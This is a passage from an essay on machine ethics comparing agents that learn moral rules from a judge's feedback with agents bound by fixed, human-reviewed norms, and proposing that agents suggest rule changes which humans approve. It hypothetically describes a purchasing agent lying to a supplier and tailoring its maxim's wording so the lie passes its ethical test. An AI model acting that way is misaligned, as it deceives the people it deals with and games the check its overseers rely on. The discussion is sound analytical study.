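5. A moral judge, who may be a human or another program, responds that the agent should have rescued the person *because* the person was drowning.
6. The agent already has this rule, so it only changes the order, to δ₁ < δ₂. In the same situation it will now attempt the rescue, even though this means pushing the other person into the water.

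The agent starts with no rules. The judge responds only to violations, so the agent learns each new rule by getting a case wrong. This is acceptable on a simulated grid but not on a real bridge.

This approach falls between supplying verdicts and leaving the agent to find its own principles. The judge supplies a verdict and a reason, and the agent applies that reason to later cases. But humans still supply the labels, the types of act and the moves that count as carrying out each type. If the label "a person on the bridge" applied however many people stood there, the agent would apply the same priority to one person and to five. The rules are also not full maxims, because they contain a circumstance and an act but no purpose.

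The agent also has no way to reject criticism. If the judge told it to wait because it was raining, and rain was one of the labels, it would adopt that rule. In this it is like version C of the purchasing agent, except that it listens to only one person. Baum and colleagues distinguish between acting on the reasons one has and acting on the reasons there really are, and they say their agent does the second only if the judge's feedback is good. For the first implementation, they planned an automatic judge with a hand-written set of rules. The agent would then copy those rules as the judge corrected its mistakes.

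They also mention basing automatic feedback on a higher moral principle. Kant's test could serve as that principle. After the purchasing agent's lie about the hospital, the judge might respond that the agent should have ordered honestly because the goods were going to an office, and attach the proof that the maxim fails. The agent could then check the proof's premises against its world model and criticise the judge in turn. For example, if one premise was that a single lie ends all trust, the agent could reply that the supplier tolerates a few.

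### The safety case for supplied formalisations

An engineer might accept that revision matters for deliberation and still prefer an agent that cannot revise its norms. Baum and colleagues contrast their design with a "normative supervisor" by Emery Neufeld and colleagues, which filters an agent's actions through a fixed set of norms in deontic logic. Reviewers can read these norms and test them on difficult cases before the agent runs, knowing that the norms will not change later.

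An agent that writes its own maxims is harder to trust because the result of the test affects what it may do. If its training rewards early deliveries, it also rewards any wording that lets the hospital lie pass the test, so the purchasing agent might learn to tailor its maxim by mentioning its empty warehouse. A human reviewer with nothing to gain from the delivery would have less reason to choose that wording. Supplied rules also make it easier to say who is responsible, since somebody wrote and approved them.

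A readable formalisation can still be wrong. Singh's condition for a well-formed maxim fits on one line and, read literally, makes the system prohibit every maxim that satisfies it. A reader can find that fault because the condition is written out, whereas a similar fault spread across the weights of a neural network could go unnoticed for much longer.

Fixed rules have a more serious weakness in cases their writers did not foresee. An agent without a type for false claims will keep lying without any inconsistency. Hooker and Kim add that a code of ethics offers little protection against a machine independent enough to ignore it. This worry applies mainly to instructions that a machine can disregard, and much less to a filter that removes forbidden acts from its options.

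Engineers could keep most of the safety and still leave room for deliberation by letting the agent propose changes but not enact them. The purchasing agent could point out that its vocabulary lacks a type, dispute a background fact or argue that the test excuses a thief. A separate program would apply the last approved version until a human accepted the change. Similarly, a judge who thinks a statute is unjust may have to apply it, but can still deliberate about it and criticise it in the judgment.

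The drawback is that the agent will sometimes have to act on a rule after finding a good argument against it. A purchasing agent can usually send an honest order or wait for an answer, and at worst the delivery is late. An agent at the bridge that finds a fault in its rules cannot wait, because the person in the water will drown before anyone approves the change.
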